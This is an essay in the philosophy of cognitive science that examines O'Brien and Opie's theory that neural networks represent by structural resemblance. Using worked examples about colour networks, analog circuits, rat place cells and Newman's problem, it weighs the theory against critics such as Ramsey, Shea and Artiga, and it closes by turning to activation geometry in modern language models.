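According to the usual account, a network computes by turning one activation pattern into another. O'Brien and Opie agree that hidden-layer patterns are representing vehicles, but these patterns are products of the processing, so their contents can't shape it. For example, when a reddish surface produces the pattern (0.83, 0.40), the weights and the input determine that pattern. If only the patterns had content, critics could fairly say that a network merely associates one idea with another.

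This is a large concession, but it applies only to the step that produces the hidden layer. The pattern (0.83, 0.40) then helps to determine the output, and O'Brien and Opie acknowledge in a footnote that relations among hidden-layer patterns affect later processing. In a network with many hidden layers, each layer's patterns help to produce the next layer's. The weights still control every step, so it's reasonable to ask whether they represent anything.

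Connectionists usually say that connection weights are representations, because the weights hold the network's long-term knowledge. The philosopher William Ramsey challenged this view in a 1997 article, *Do connectionist representations earn their explanatory keep?* In a classical program, a specific stored rule often governs a given step, so citing the rule's content helps to explain the step. A trained network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, and no single weight encodes a command. Ramsey concluded, in words that O'Brien and Opie quote, that nothing "requires us to view the weights as representations", and recommended treating networks as dynamical systems instead of computers.

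O'Brien and Opie had simply asserted in an earlier paper, *Radical Connectionism*, that weights embody a resemblance to the task domain. Their example was NETtalk, a 1987 network by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg that converts written English into speech sounds. But O'Brien and Opie cited an analysis of the activation patterns across NETtalk's 80 hidden units, which isn't direct evidence about the weights. To answer Ramsey, they had to examine the weights themselves.

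### Twenty networks with unrelated weights

O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, on Laakso and Cottrell's colour-naming task until each was close to 100% accurate. They then calculated the correlation between the hidden-layer weights of each of the 190 pairs of networks. The correlations were normally distributed around zero. O'Brien and Opie concluded that the weights of these networks have no simple relationship to each other, and so probably have no simple relationship to the task.

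The test can make two networks seem to have opposite weights when they differ only in the order of their hidden units, which is arbitrary. The small network at the start of this report has two hidden units, one with incoming weights of 2, −1 and 0 and the other with −1, 2 and 1. Swapping the units, along with their outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output for any input. But it changes the list of incoming weights from (2, −1, 0, −1, 2, 1) to (−1, 2, 1, 2, −1, 0), and the correlation between these lists is −1.

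The numbering of the hidden units probably doesn't fully explain the result. If all 20 networks had contained the same three hidden units in random orders, about one pair of networks in six would have had them in the same order, with a correlation of 1. A smooth bell curve around zero suggests that the networks differed in other ways too. Pairing each hidden unit with the most similar unit in the other network before calculating the correlation would test this, but O'Brien and Opie don't mention doing so.

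### Fan-ins as filters

O'Brien and Opie next looked at smaller groups of weights, called fan-ins. A fan-in is the list of weights leading into one hidden unit, so a network with 61 inputs and three hidden units has three fan-ins of 61 weights each. They trained a series of such networks to sort about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue. They plotted each fan-in as a curve of weight against input wavelength, next to the average spectrum for each colour.

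O'Brien and Opie show a network they call typical, in which one fan-in has much the same shape as the mean red spectrum, another the mean green spectrum, and the third the mean blue. Each fan-in's weights are larger at the wavelengths where cards of the matching colour reflect more light. They count this as a structural resemblance because the weights are physical magnitudes and the relations among the weights match the relations among amounts of light.

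They think this resemblance explains how the network works, because each hidden unit's weighted sum is the dot product of its fan-in and the input. Suppose there are three inputs, for long-, middle- and short-wavelength light, and typical red, green and blue cards produce the values in the table. Suppose also that a hidden unit has the fan-in (2, −0.5, −1). Like the red card's spectrum, this fan-in is highest for long wavelengths and lowest for short ones.

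| Card | Input | Dot product with (2, −0.5, −1) | Activation of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Green | (0.3, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.2 − 0.15 − 0.9 = −0.85 | 0.30 |

The unit filters for red because it becomes more active the more closely the input's shape resembles its fan-in's. Three such units, one for each colour, place each card in activation space according to how red, green and blue its spectrum is. The resemblance in the weights thus produces the arrangement of patterns in that space. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the contents of the fan-ins influence the processing, so networks are genuine computers.

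However, a dot product depends on the input's brightness as well as its shape, and brighter inputs give larger sums. If the fan-in were an exact copy of the red spectrum, (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), a red card would give a sum of 0.86, but a white card that reflects 0.9 at every wavelength would give 1.08. The negative weights in the table's fan-in prevent this by reducing the white card's sum to 0.45. A good filter for red has to respond weakly to other things, and weights that exactly copy the red spectrum may do this badly.

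The best filter sometimes doesn't have the shape of any category's average. To tell red cards from green ones, a unit could use the difference between their spectra, (0.6, −0.6, −0.1), as its weights. The result is 0.41 for the red card and −0.32 for the green. The lowest weight is for middle-wavelength light, although the red card reflects short-wavelength light least.

### Whether the result extends to other networks

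The published evidence for the fan-in account comes from a single network, whose curves O'Brien and Opie compared by eye. That network had the same number of hidden units as colours, which makes it easy for each unit to specialise in one colour. Townsend examined networks that sort five hues. In two networks with five hidden units, some fan-ins looked like mean spectra and others did not. In networks with 2, 3, 4 or 25 hidden units, the fan-ins had no obvious similarity to mean spectra, and some were very jagged. Townsend thinks the account has strong theoretical foundations, but can't see how to apply it to networks in general.

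Backpropagation helps to explain both results. Each time the network sees a card during training, the procedure changes a fan-in by adding or subtracting some multiple of that card's spectrum. By the end of training, the fan-in of hidden unit $j$ is therefore

$$\mathbf{w}_j^{\text{final}}=\mathbf{w}_j^{\text{start}}+\sum_n a_{jn}\,\mathbf{x}_n$$

where $\mathbf{x}_n$ is the spectrum of card $n$ and $a_{jn}$ is the total multiple of it that training has added. Every fan-in is a mixture of spectra on top of its random starting weights. With three colours and three units, each mixture can consist mostly of one colour. With five colours and two units, at least one unit has to help distinguish several colours, so its mixture will be harder to recognise. Townsend likewise suggests that mean spectra may be spread across the fan-ins in complicated combinations. The jagged shapes may be left over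 from the starting weights, since adding smooth spectra to a jagged curve doesn't make it smooth.

This makes the resemblance weaker evidence. Some likeness between fan-ins and spectra is almost inevitable, because the learning rule builds the fan-ins out of spectra. O'Brien and Opie could say that a fan-in made from several colours resembles a contrast between them, which is also a feature of the task domain. But then almost every trained fan-in would resemble something in the domain, even in networks that learned the task badly.

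The account partly answers Ramsey's challenge. Ramsey considered single weights and the whole set of weights, and fan-ins lie between the two. When a fan-in has the shape of the mean red spectrum, describing it as a filter for red helps explain what its unit does, which a list of 61 numbers would not make clear. However, nobody has found an equally helpful description for Townsend's less tidy networks, so Ramsey's challenge still applies to them.

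### A block on a spring

O'Brien and Opie hold that networks compute by exploiting structural resemblance, which is their definition of analog computation. They explain the difference between analog and digital computation in a 2009 paper, by modelling the same physical system in both ways. A block hangs from a spring, and someone pulls it down and lets it go. It bounces up and down, and friction inside the spring gradually brings it to rest. If $x$ is the block's distance from its resting position, $m$ its mass, $c$ the amount of friction and $k$ the stiffness of the spring, then

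$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}+c\frac{dx}{dt}+kx=0$$

To model this digitally, a programmer divides time into short steps of length $\Delta t$ and has the computer calculate the position and the velocity $v$ at each step from those at the step before:

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+v_n\,\Delta t,\qquad v_{n+1}=v_n\left(1-\frac{c\,\Delta t}{m}\right)-x_n\frac{k\,\Delta t}{m}$$

Suppose that $m$ is 1 kilogram, $k$ is 4 newtons per metre, $c$ is 0.2 kilograms per second, and the block starts motionless 2 centimetres below its resting position. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the calculated position is 2 centimetres after one step, 1.92 after two and 1.76 after three. The block's real position after 0.3 seconds is about 1.66 centimetres, and shorter steps would make the calculation more accurate.

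The analog model is an electric circuit with an inductor, a resistor and a capacitor. The current $I$ in this circuit obeys an equation of the same form:

$$L\frac{d^2I}{dt^2}+R\frac{dI}{dt}+\frac{1}{C}I=0$$

| Block on a spring | Electric circuit |
|---|---|
| Distance from resting position, $x$ | Current, $I$ |
| Mass, $m$ | Inductance, $L$ |
| Friction, $c$ | Resistance, $R$ |
| Stiffness of the spring, $k$ | 1 / capacitance, $1/C$ |

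The capacitor alternately stores and releases energy, as the spring does, and the resistor turns some of it into heat, as friction does. If the engineer chooses matching values, a current that starts at 2 amperes will be at about 1.66 amperes after 0.3 seconds. The circuit behaves like the block because similar laws govern both, and neither of them calculates this number. To find the block's velocity as well, the engineer can add a differentiator, a device whose output is proportional to the rate at which the current changes.

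O'Brien and Opie conclude that representation has a direct role in analog computation and an indirect one in digital computation. The differentiator responds to changes in the current, and the current represents the block's position because of those same changes. In the digital computer, the physical form of the symbols has no such connection to the block. Someone first had to describe the block in an equation, and what the equation's terms represent explains why the program has its rules, but the machine then only follows those rules.

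This contrast is too sharp as a description of how people used analog computers. In *Analog Computation and Representation*, Maley (2020) describes modelling a mass on a spring with the most common kind of electronic analog computer. The engineer wrote down the equation, rearranged it, and connected adders, integrators and other components to match its terms. Analog modelling therefore often began with a formal description too, although this wasn't always necessary, because the machines could also include components that copied a measured relationship for which nobody had an equation. O'Brien and Opie's point about the vehicles still holds, because the voltage in such a machine rises and falls with the quantity it represents.

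### Maley's definition of analog

O'Brien and Opie, like Maley, reject the common view that analog means continuous and digital means discrete. A clock whose minute hand jumps once a minute is still analog, because the order of positions around the dial matches the order of times. Maley adds historical evidence that analog computers had components that produced abrupt steps in voltage, because engineers needed to model things that change abruptly.

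Maley defines analog representation in terms of a single physical magnitude rather than resemblance between two systems. A representation of a quantity $Q$ is analog if the amount of some physical property $P$ represents $Q$, and $P$ consistently rises or consistently falls as $Q$ rises. The definition also includes a resolution, so that tiny wobbles in a clock hand don't count as representing different times. In analog computation, a mechanism manipulates such representations by responding to $P$ and producing further analog representations. A mercury thermometer is an analog representation but not a computer, because the mercury expands by itself and no mechanism manipulates it.

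The two accounts agree about thermometers, clocks and circuits, but they have different aims. Maley assumes that something is a representation and asks whether it is analog. O'Brien and Opie also want resemblance to explain how the vehicle gets its content.

It's unclear how Maley's definition would apply to a hidden layer, because it covers one magnitude at a time and Maley leaves its extension to several dimensions for later work. A neuron's firing rate could be an analog representation of how red a surface is, if it rises steadily with redness. But hues form a circle, and a single magnitude can't keep rising all the way around a circle and end up where it started, so representing the whole circle takes at least two units. O'Brien and Opie's definition isn't limited to single magnitudes, since it allows any physical relations among whole patterns.

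In *The Role of Analog Computation in Path Integrating Behaviour*, Farquharson (2018) applies the Adelaide view to desert ants, which keep track of their position as they search for food. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argued that connectionists can't explain this ability. Farquharson replies that Gallistel mistakes connectionism for a theory of symbols, and models the ants' navigation with networks that represent directions and distances by physical analogy. On this view, connectionism is distinctive because of the intrinsic physical properties of its vehicles.

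### Numbers in digital hardware

If those physical properties are essential, it matters what a network is made of. O'Brien and Opie trained simulated networks, as most artificial networks are, though Townsend notes that engineers are also developing hardware versions. The activation levels in present-day language models are also numbers in a computer's memory. A researcher can calculate the distance between two patterns of these numbers, but it's not obvious that this distance is a physical relation between two vehicles.

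Maley uses binary numerals to explain the difficulty. A digital computer might represent nine with four voltages that stand for the digits 1001, and ten with four that stand for 1010. Going from nine to ten, one voltage rises, one falls and two stay the same. Representing a larger number therefore doesn't require a larger physical quantity in the hardware.

Differences between the voltages also fail to match differences between the numbers. In the same notation, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so all four voltages change when the number goes up by one. Only one voltage changes between 0 and 8. If these numbers were a unit's activation levels, the adjacent levels 7 and 8 would have the most different physical states. Real models use longer and more complicated number formats, which have the same problem. An analog device that used 7 volts for 7 and 8 volts for 8 would preserve the differences between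 the numbers.

In their 1999 article on consciousness, O'Brien and Opie argued that digital simulations of networks have no conscious experience, just as a simulated hurricane isn't a hurricane. In their view, an activation pattern in a real network is a physical object made of connected parts, each of which has some physical property to a certain degree, while a digital simulation contains only symbols that describe such a pattern.

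The same reasoning applies to content. If no physical relations among the stored numbers match relations in the task domain, a simulated network does not structurally resemble anything in that domain, and only describes a network that would. O'Brien and Opie supported their view by pointing out that simulations are much slower than real networks, which shows that the two have different causal powers. This support is weaker now that digital chips run networks with many billions of weights at conversational speed, but the argument from physical structure doesn't depend on speed.

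The strict answer doesn't seriously undermine the evidence for the theory, even though Cottrell's face network and Townsend's 660 colour networks were simulations too. Meteorologists can learn about hurricanes from simulated ones, and the numbers in a simulated network show what activity a physical network with those weights would have. The results can support a claim about brains even if the simulations represent nothing themselves.

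A more serious problem is that simulated networks can perform real tasks. Unlike a simulated hurricane, which doesn't blow down real houses, a simulated colour network connected to a camera and a robotic arm could sort real cards, much as a simulated calculator gives correct sums. If the simulated network lacks structural resemblance but still responds selectively to the cards, then resemblance isn't necessary to explain this ability, contrary to O'Brien's 2015 argument.

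O'Brien and Opie could reply that a digital computer owes its abilities to a programmer's description of the task. This reply works for the block on the spring, because the programmer started from an equation about the block. But the programmer of a colour network describes units, weights and a learning rule, and doesn't need to know which spectra look red. As O'Brien and Opie argued in 1999, the brain surely isn't a digital machine that simulates a network, but this doesn't help their case, because a language model is such a machine.

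The strict answer also makes content depend on hardware differences that don't affect behaviour. In one type of analog chip, each weight is the conductance of a tiny component, and each input is a voltage. The current through a component is its conductance multiplied by the voltage, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. Voltages of 0.9 and 0.2 volts across conductances of 2 and 1 millisiemens give a total of 1.8 + 0.2 = 2 milliamperes, so the wire physically produces a dot product. If an engineer copied a language model's weights from a digital computer to such a chip, and the chip was precise enough to give the same answers, the strict theorist would have to say that only the copy's states structurally resemble anything. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain, wouldn't all qualify, because some store their numbers digitally.

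A more liberal answer is that physical relations among vehicles can include causal ones. The voltages for 7 and 8 have little in common, but the computer's arithmetic circuits treat them as neighbouring numbers whenever they multiply them by a weight. Distances between patterns also have consequences in the machine. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are two patterns and $\mathbf{w}$ is the fan-in of a unit in the next layer, then

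$$|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}|\le\|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\|$$

In words, the signals that the unit receives from the two patterns can differ by at most the distance between the patterns multiplied by the length of the fan-in. For example, a unit with the fan-in (1, −1) receives a signal of 0.8 from the earlier pattern for red (0.9, 0.1), 0.4 from orange (0.7, 0.3) and −0.8 from blue (0.1, 0.9). Red and orange are close together, so their effects on the unit must be similar. The limit applies to both digital computers and brains, and doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the voltages.

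The liberal answer lets researchers apply the theory to present-day models, but it gives up much of what made the theory distinctive. The order of the stored numbers comes from the arithmetic circuits, so the resemblance is functional, like that of the wired lamps, rather than structural. A theory based on functional resemblance is close to the functional-role theories that O'Brien and Opie wanted to replace, and it faces the same charge of circularity that they made against those theories.

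Causal relations also don't determine a unique set of distances, because rescaling a hidden unit and its outgoing weights can change which patterns are closest together without changing any later signal. The strict theorist can use a brain's actual firing rates to decide between the original and rescaled arrangements, but for a digital computer the liberal theorist has only the causal relations, which are the same in both.

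## What must be added to resemblance to fix content

The activation patterns for red, orange and blue light match three suitcases just as well as they match the lights, and they also match three towns at 0, 50 and 180 kilometres along a road. Resemblance alone therefore can't determine what the patterns represent. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy objection.

More patterns narrow the possible contents, but not always by much. For example, ten evenly spaced hues on a colour circle have the same arrangement as the ten stages of any regular cycle. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) points out that a ten-stage cycle of neural activity corresponds to ten major stages in the life of a perennial plant.

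### Newman's problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed how general the difficulty is. Bertrand Russell had argued a year earlier, in *The Analysis of Matter*, that we know only the structure of the physical world. On his view, we can know that unobserved things stand in relations that form a certain pattern, but not what those relations are. Newman replied that any collection of the right number of things has relations that form that pattern. If Russell were right, science could therefore discover only how many things the unobserved world contains.

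The proof is short. Let $r$ be a relation among some vehicles, and let $f$ pair each vehicle with a different object from any collection of the same size. Then define a relation $r^*$ among the objects:

$$r^*\big(f(v_1),\dots,f(v_n)\big)\iff r(v_1,\dots,v_n)$$

The two systems now match perfectly, whatever the objects are. For example, a spoon, a candle and a shoe match the red, orange and blue patterns, because some relation holds among the three objects exactly when "closer together" holds among the corresponding patterns.

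Requiring such a relation to be real, and not just a list of which things go with which, excludes nothing. Newman showed this with an example, which Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. In the example, a relation links one object to each of three others and links no other pairs. If we label the first object with the Latin letter a, and the others with the Greek letters α, β and γ, then "has a label from a different alphabet" is a real relation that links exactly the same pairs. We can do something similar for any list. Russell could have said that only *important* relations count, but he had no way to explain what makes one important, because on his theory we know nothing about these relations beyond which things they connect.

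O'Brien and Opie require the relations among the vehicles to be physical. This limits what can serve as a vehicle for a given set of objects. But it doesn't limit what a given set of vehicles represents, because Newman's recipe works just as well when $r$ is a physical relation between activation patterns. Extending the requirement to the objects would rule out the spoon, the candle and the shoe, but not the towns, since distance along a road is as physical as a difference in wavelength. Shea also thinks requiring natural relations would exclude too much.

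A theory of content, however, can appeal to causes, behaviour and history to single out the right relations, as long as it doesn't presuppose representation. Russell couldn't do this because his theory ruled out knowing anything about them beyond their structure. Newman's argument, like Goodman's point that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not, shows that resemblance needs a supplement but leaves open whether one could work.

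### Anchoring vehicles through behaviour

O'Brien adds interpretation to resemblance. Vehicles change how a system is disposed to behave, and these changes limit the whole set of vehicles to representing one domain. Resemblance then determines what each vehicle represents within that domain. For example, a thermostat's behaviour restricts the domain to the temperature of the surrounding air, and the match between the curvatures of its bimetallic strip and air temperatures determines which temperature each curvature represents.

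This easily rules out the towns, because if the patterns control a robotic arm that sorts coloured cards, the arm's behaviour has nothing to do with towns. But it also makes it less clear what resemblance contributes. If the pattern (0.9, 0.1) makes the arm put a card in the bin for red cards, this behaviour already connects the pattern with red, whatever its distances to other patterns. As with the scrambled thermostat strip, an engineer could rearrange the patterns and rewire the arm so that it still sorted the cards correctly.

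Resemblance does more to fix content when a vehicle has no response of its own. Suppose a new card produces the pattern (0.8, 0.2), halfway between the patterns for red and orange, and the arm has no bin for that card. The pattern's position is a reason to say that it represents a reddish orange. Similarly, an unlabelled dot on a map represents a particular place because of its distances from the labelled dots.

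Even when the domain is settled, resemblance alone can't fix content. For example, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten evenly spaced patterns on a circle with ten evenly spaced hues. Only 20 of these preserve every distance (ten rotations and ten that go round the circle in the opposite direction), and only one of the 20 pairs all the patterns with the right hues. Something other than resemblance has to connect two neighbouring patterns with their hues, and then resemblance determines the other eight. Resemblance therefore plays a substantial role, but only in extending content from some vehicles to others.

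It is also unclear what the behaviour is directed at. O'Brien says a vehicle must modify the system's dispositions *towards the represented object*. A frog that snaps at passing flies will also snap at a dark pellet on the end of a wire. Its disposition is at once towards flies, small dark moving things and food, and a complete list of what the frog would do doesn't determine which of them is the represented object.

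Shea settles the content by asking why frogs have this disposition. They have it because catching nutritious things helped their ancestors survive, and catching small, dark things helped only when those things were nutritious. This explanation doesn't decide between flies and flying nutritious objects, and Shea accepts that indeterminacy. But it does provide a standard of success, which dispositions alone don't. By that standard, snapping at the pellet is a failure, even though the frog was as disposed to snap at it as at a fly.

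### How a vehicle can be wrong

A theory of content also needs a standard of this kind to explain error. If a vehicle represents whatever it resembles, it seems unable to represent something it doesn't resemble. Suppose a map shows a bridge to the north of a church, but in the real town the bridge is to the south. The map resembles some other possible town more closely than the real one. A pure resemblance theory seems to imply that the map represents that other town accurately.

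In his 1996 book, Cummins answered this by separating a representation's target from its content. The target is what the representation ought to represent on a particular occasion, which depends on how the system uses it. The content is what it depicts, which for Cummins depends on its structure. Error is a mismatch between the two. The map depicts a town with its bridge to the north, but people use it to represent the real town, so the map is wrong because it fails to resemble that town.

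O'Brien's account fits this well if behaviour fixes the target and resemblance fixes the content. But the weak definition of second-order resemblance requires only some of the relations to match, so it doesn't distinguish a relation that is wrong from one that plays no part in the representation. On a map, for example, a misplaced bridge is a mistake, but a bay's name printed out at sea is not a mistake about where the bay is.

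Because of this gap, the same facts about a network can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a red card produces the pattern (0.9, 0.1), an orange card (0.1, 0.9) and a blue card (0.7, 0.3), so the patterns for orange and blue are swapped relative to the earlier network. If resemblance determines which colour each pattern represents, (0.7, 0.3) represents orange. The network then represents the relations among the colours correctly but misidentifies every blue card as orange and every orange card as blue. If a pattern's usual cause determines what it represents, the network identifies every card correctly but misrepresents orange as less like red than blue is.

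Suppose also that the outgoing weights send every card to the right bin. The first diagnosis is then hard to believe, because the network would have to be constantly mistaken about cards it always sorts correctly. The second is plausible only if something in the network relies on the distances between patterns. If nothing does, the network is right about the cards but doesn't represent how similar they are.

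### Exploited resemblance

Shea, who counts a resemblance as a representation only if the system uses it, starts from a structural correspondence, in which a function $f$ maps the vehicles onto some objects so that a relation $V$ among the vehicles matches a relation $H$ among the objects:

$$V(v_i,v_j)\iff H\big(f(v_i),f(v_j)\big)$$

Unlike O'Brien and Opie's weak definition, this one requires the match to hold in both directions, but it lets two vehicles share an object. Correspondences of this kind are as cheap as Newman's argument implies. Shea therefore adds two conditions that make a correspondence *exploitable*:

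- The system's processing is systematically sensitive to $V$. It treats the relation in the same way whichever pair of vehicles has it.
- The objects and the relation $H$ matter to the system, given the tasks it has to perform.

An exploitable correspondence fixes content if it helps to explain how the system performs those tasks, and does so directly rather than through some other correspondence. In that case, $V$ holding between two vehicles represents that $H$ holds between the two corresponding objects. A task in this sense is an outcome that the system can produce in a range of circumstances, and that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has helped to maintain. Deliberate design can do the same for an artefact.

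Shea illustrates the difference with the British survey of India. The pebbles on a London parade ground already corresponded to India's settlements, mountains and rivers under some mapping or other. The surveyors made a sheet of paper on which a relation that people can easily see corresponds to one that mattered to the colonial government, distance on the ground.

Shea's main biological example is the rat's hippocampus, which Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also discuss. It contains location-sensitive cells called place cells. Nearness between places corresponds to co-activation between their cells, the tendency of one cell's activity to set off another's. The cells don't form a map in the ordinary sense, because cells for neighbouring places are not next to each other in the brain. Before a rat sets out, and while it rests, its place cells sometimes fire in sequences that correspond to routes,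 including the route it is about to take to food. These sequences are well documented. Shea also supposes that the rat compares several of them and follows the shortest, but this is a hypothesis.

In a made-up example, the rat can reach food by a 2-metre or a 3-metre route, and the corresponding sequences take 20 and 30 milliseconds. The rat takes the 2-metre route because its sequence is shorter. An experimenter then weakens one connection, so that the first sequence takes 35 milliseconds. The rat now takes the 3-metre route because the relation between the cells is wrong, even though every cell still fires in exactly the right place.

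On Shea's account, each cell represents its place because its activity correlates with the rat's being there, and co-activation represents nearness because it corresponds to nearness and the rat relies on that correspondence. He adds that a new cell with no sensitivity to location could come to represent a place just through its co-activation with the others. As with the unlabelled dot on the map, resemblance extends content from anchored vehicles to an unanchored one.

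This requirement excludes some tempting cases. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and some relation among the calls is bound to match how high above the ground these predators usually are. But a monkey that hears one call doesn't compare it with the others, so this relation represents nothing. Shea draws the same conclusion about the honeybee's dance. Similar dances indicate similar directions, but a bee that follows one dance doesn't compare it with another. A network that classifies one input at a time is more like these bees than like the rat.

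Brains may sometimes use distances in activation space in the required way. Shea describes an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, who trained people on bird silhouettes that varied in leg length and neck length, and then had them morph one bird into another. Distances between patterns of brain activity matched differences in the two features combined. To decide what such distances represent, Shea proposes asking which correspondence would improve performance most if it became more accurate. A better match with leg length alone would help somewhat, and a better match with image size would hardly help, so similarity in both features is the best candidate. The test doesn't always favour the most accurate match. When animals bolt at noises, there is usually no predator, but bolting is worthwhile because sometimes there is one.

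Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, who require that similarity cause success, would agree with Shea about the rat with the weakened connection. Their requirement differs from his for a creature with no past, such as Swampman. Swampman's inner map could meet their condition by guiding him successfully from his first step, whereas Shea's tasks usually depend on a history. This advantage over Shea's account is limited, because something still has to make one outcome a success and another a failure. For a rat, the obvious explanation of why finding food counts as success appeals to history, namely that food has kept rats alive.

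O'Brien and Opie's theory also has trouble with the rat's map, the best-known example of a resemblance that a brain exploits. Shea requires that $V$ exist independently of how later processing reacts to the vehicles, which excludes relations like "gets the same response" and is close to O'Brien and Opie's demand for physical relations. But co-activation is a causal relation, because one cell sets off another through the connections between them. By O'Brien and Opie's definitions, the map therefore looks like a functional resemblance, similar to the lamps that switch each other on. They could reply that the delay between two cells' firing is a physical relation, but so is the delay between two lamps switching on. They must either widen their idea of structural resemblance or give up this example.

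### Whether detectors are a different kind of representation

Many philosophers hope that exploited resemblance will separate real representations from mere detectors, which respond to one kind of thing and trigger a particular effect. William Ramsey drew this distinction in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, arguing that inner models represent but that a detector is only a step between a cause and its effect, like the sensor that turns on an automatic tap when hands appear.

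Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, replied that the categories of detector and inner model coincide. The order of positions on a car's fuel gauge corresponds to the order of amounts of fuel. The oil light has only two states, but the relation between them also corresponds to a relation between two conditions of the engine, so it is still a measuring instrument, though it makes fewer distinctions than the gauge. Conversely, an inner model must respond to the thing it models, so it meets the conditions for being a detector.

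Morgan's biological example is the circadian clock, which keeps an organism's activities in step with day and night. Its cycle matches the earth's rotation, daylight keeps it on time, and it guides behaviour, so it counts as both a model and a detector. Since plants have such clocks too, Morgan concludes that neither notion captures anything distinctively mental. Morgan accepts that models and detectors differ in degree but thinks this is irrelevant, because a richer match lets a representation express more without making it any more of a representation.

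Nirshberg and Shapiro, and later Marco Facchin, also argued that ordinary detectors satisfy the usual definitions of structural representation. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, suggests that the two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a system can exploit a set of vehicles without exploiting the relations between them. For example, crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats, and a cricket uses the two states of such a cell but not the relation between them. If the cell fired 50 times faster when ultrasound was present than when it was absent, raising the ratio to 100 would not change the cricket's chances of escape, provided that the cell still switched on and off at the right times.

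This is the best reply to Morgan. It also applies to the oil light, because it doesn't matter how much the lit state differs from the unlit one. Changing only the relations makes the rat do worse but not the cricket.

Artiga extends the point to a light-sensitive cell whose firing rate varies smoothly with brightness. A list that pairs each rate with a brightness and an effect would explain how the cell works, without mentioning any relation between the rates. But the list seems insufficient when a system must respond to a brightness it hasn't met, because its response then depends on how the rates are ordered. Suppose an animal has learned how to respond to brightness levels of 10 and 20 and now meets 15. If the firing rates follow the order of the brightness levels, the new rate falls between the two familiar ones, and a smoothly varying mechanism will produce an intermediate response.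 If the order is scrambled, the animal can still learn the right responses to 10 and 20, but its response to 15 will be arbitrary.

Shea recognises this benefit in the honeybee's dance, which works for new directions and sends the bees roughly the right way even when it is slightly off. He classifies the dance as a systematic correlation rather than an exploited structural correspondence. O'Brien and Opie still have good reason to count it as exploited resemblance, since the benefit depends on an order among the vehicles. Trained networks are useful largely because they handle new inputs, so this may be the most promising place to look for exploited resemblance in them.

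Requiring a system to use relations doesn't settle the dispute, because some very simple mechanisms use them too. A bee that learns to associate yellow with nectar relies on a connection between two inner states, and the connection helps only if yellow flowers tend to contain nectar. Artiga notes that this mechanism might consist of just two connected detectors.

Defenders can tighten the definition further by requiring a component that responds to the relation, a variety of mathematical operations on the vehicles, or "offline" use, when the represented things are absent. Artiga suspects that these additions, rather than resemblance, are then what make something a representation. Planning a route to somewhere out of sight looks like a clear case of representation, whatever the format of the plan. The additions also don't reliably occur together. For example, a circadian clock can keep time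 for days without light, but it is a simple mechanism.

A defender of the theory can answer that offline planning succeeds only because the rat's map matches its environment. If a resting rat's sequences corresponded to no real routes, comparing them would be no better than guessing. Artiga grants that correspondences contribute to success, but doubts that this contribution is what makes a mechanism a representation. The rat example doesn't settle the question, because the rat's map both matches the environment and is used offline.

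The best case for detectors, by contrast, doesn't depend on structure. Rupert proposes that a detector becomes a *mental* representation when it belongs to a system that explains intelligent behaviour, helps to guide behaviour concerning the thing it detects, and owes this role to distinctively cognitive processes, among which Rupert includes backpropagation. A hidden-layer pattern for red could meet all three conditions in a sufficiently capable network, wherever the pattern for orange lay in activation space.

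This dispute matters less to O'Brien and Opie than to Ramsey, because Ramsey wanted to know which mechanisms are representations, while they want to know what fixes content, a question Artiga explicitly leaves aside. O'Brien's main example, the thermostat, is a standard case of a detector, so he can welcome Morgan's conclusion that detectors resemble what they detect.

The stricter standard is harder for O'Brien to accept because it would rule out the thermostat, his leading example of content fixed by resemblance. A thermostat with a fixed setting never compares one curvature with another and has no new cases to extend its response to, so on Shea's account its curvature would represent temperature by correlation.

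### Conditions for a network

If O'Brien and Opie accept these additions, a trained network's activation patterns represent a task domain by resemblance only if the network meets five conditions:

1. **Match.** Relations among the patterns correspond to relations among things in the domain, over enough patterns to exclude most other pairings.
2. **Independence.** The relations hold among the patterns themselves, and not merely because later layers react to the patterns in similar ways.
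3. **Use.** Later processing responds systematically to those relations, for example by comparing patterns or by extending a learned response to new ones.
4. **Success.** The relations in the domain matter to a task that training has shaped the network to perform. Disrupting the match would make the network worse at this task, even if each familiar pattern kept its usual cause and its usual response.
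5. **Anchoring.** Causes or behaviour connect some of the patterns with particular things in the domain, so that a pattern can be wrong about a thing it fails to match.

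## Activation geometry in modern deep networks

Of these five conditions, a match is the easiest to check in a network. Researchers have found activations that match colours, places, dates, months and the lengths of lines of text. Use is harder to establish, because it requires changing the activations and observing what the network then does. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against treating a match as enough for representation. Some matches are coincidences. Others are by-products, in which a network's states match one structure only because that structure resembles another, which explains the network's success.

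These networks run on digital hardware, so the relations among their stored numbers are not structural on the strict reading of O'Brien and Opie's theory. The experiments are still relevant because they show which relations a trained network depends on.

### How a language model differs from a small network

Most of the studies concern language models, networks that predict how a text continues. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through many layers, and each layer adds a value to each number. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model used in several of these studies, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token. An activation pattern is the list for one token after one layer, so each token in this model has 32 patterns. The patterns for the months can form a circle at one layer but not at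 another.

The patterns also depend on context. A given card always produces the same hidden-layer pattern in the colour network, but in a language model the token "May" has a different pattern in "the first of May" than in "Theresa May". Researchers deal with this by averaging each word's patterns over many sentences or by putting each word into the same template sentence.

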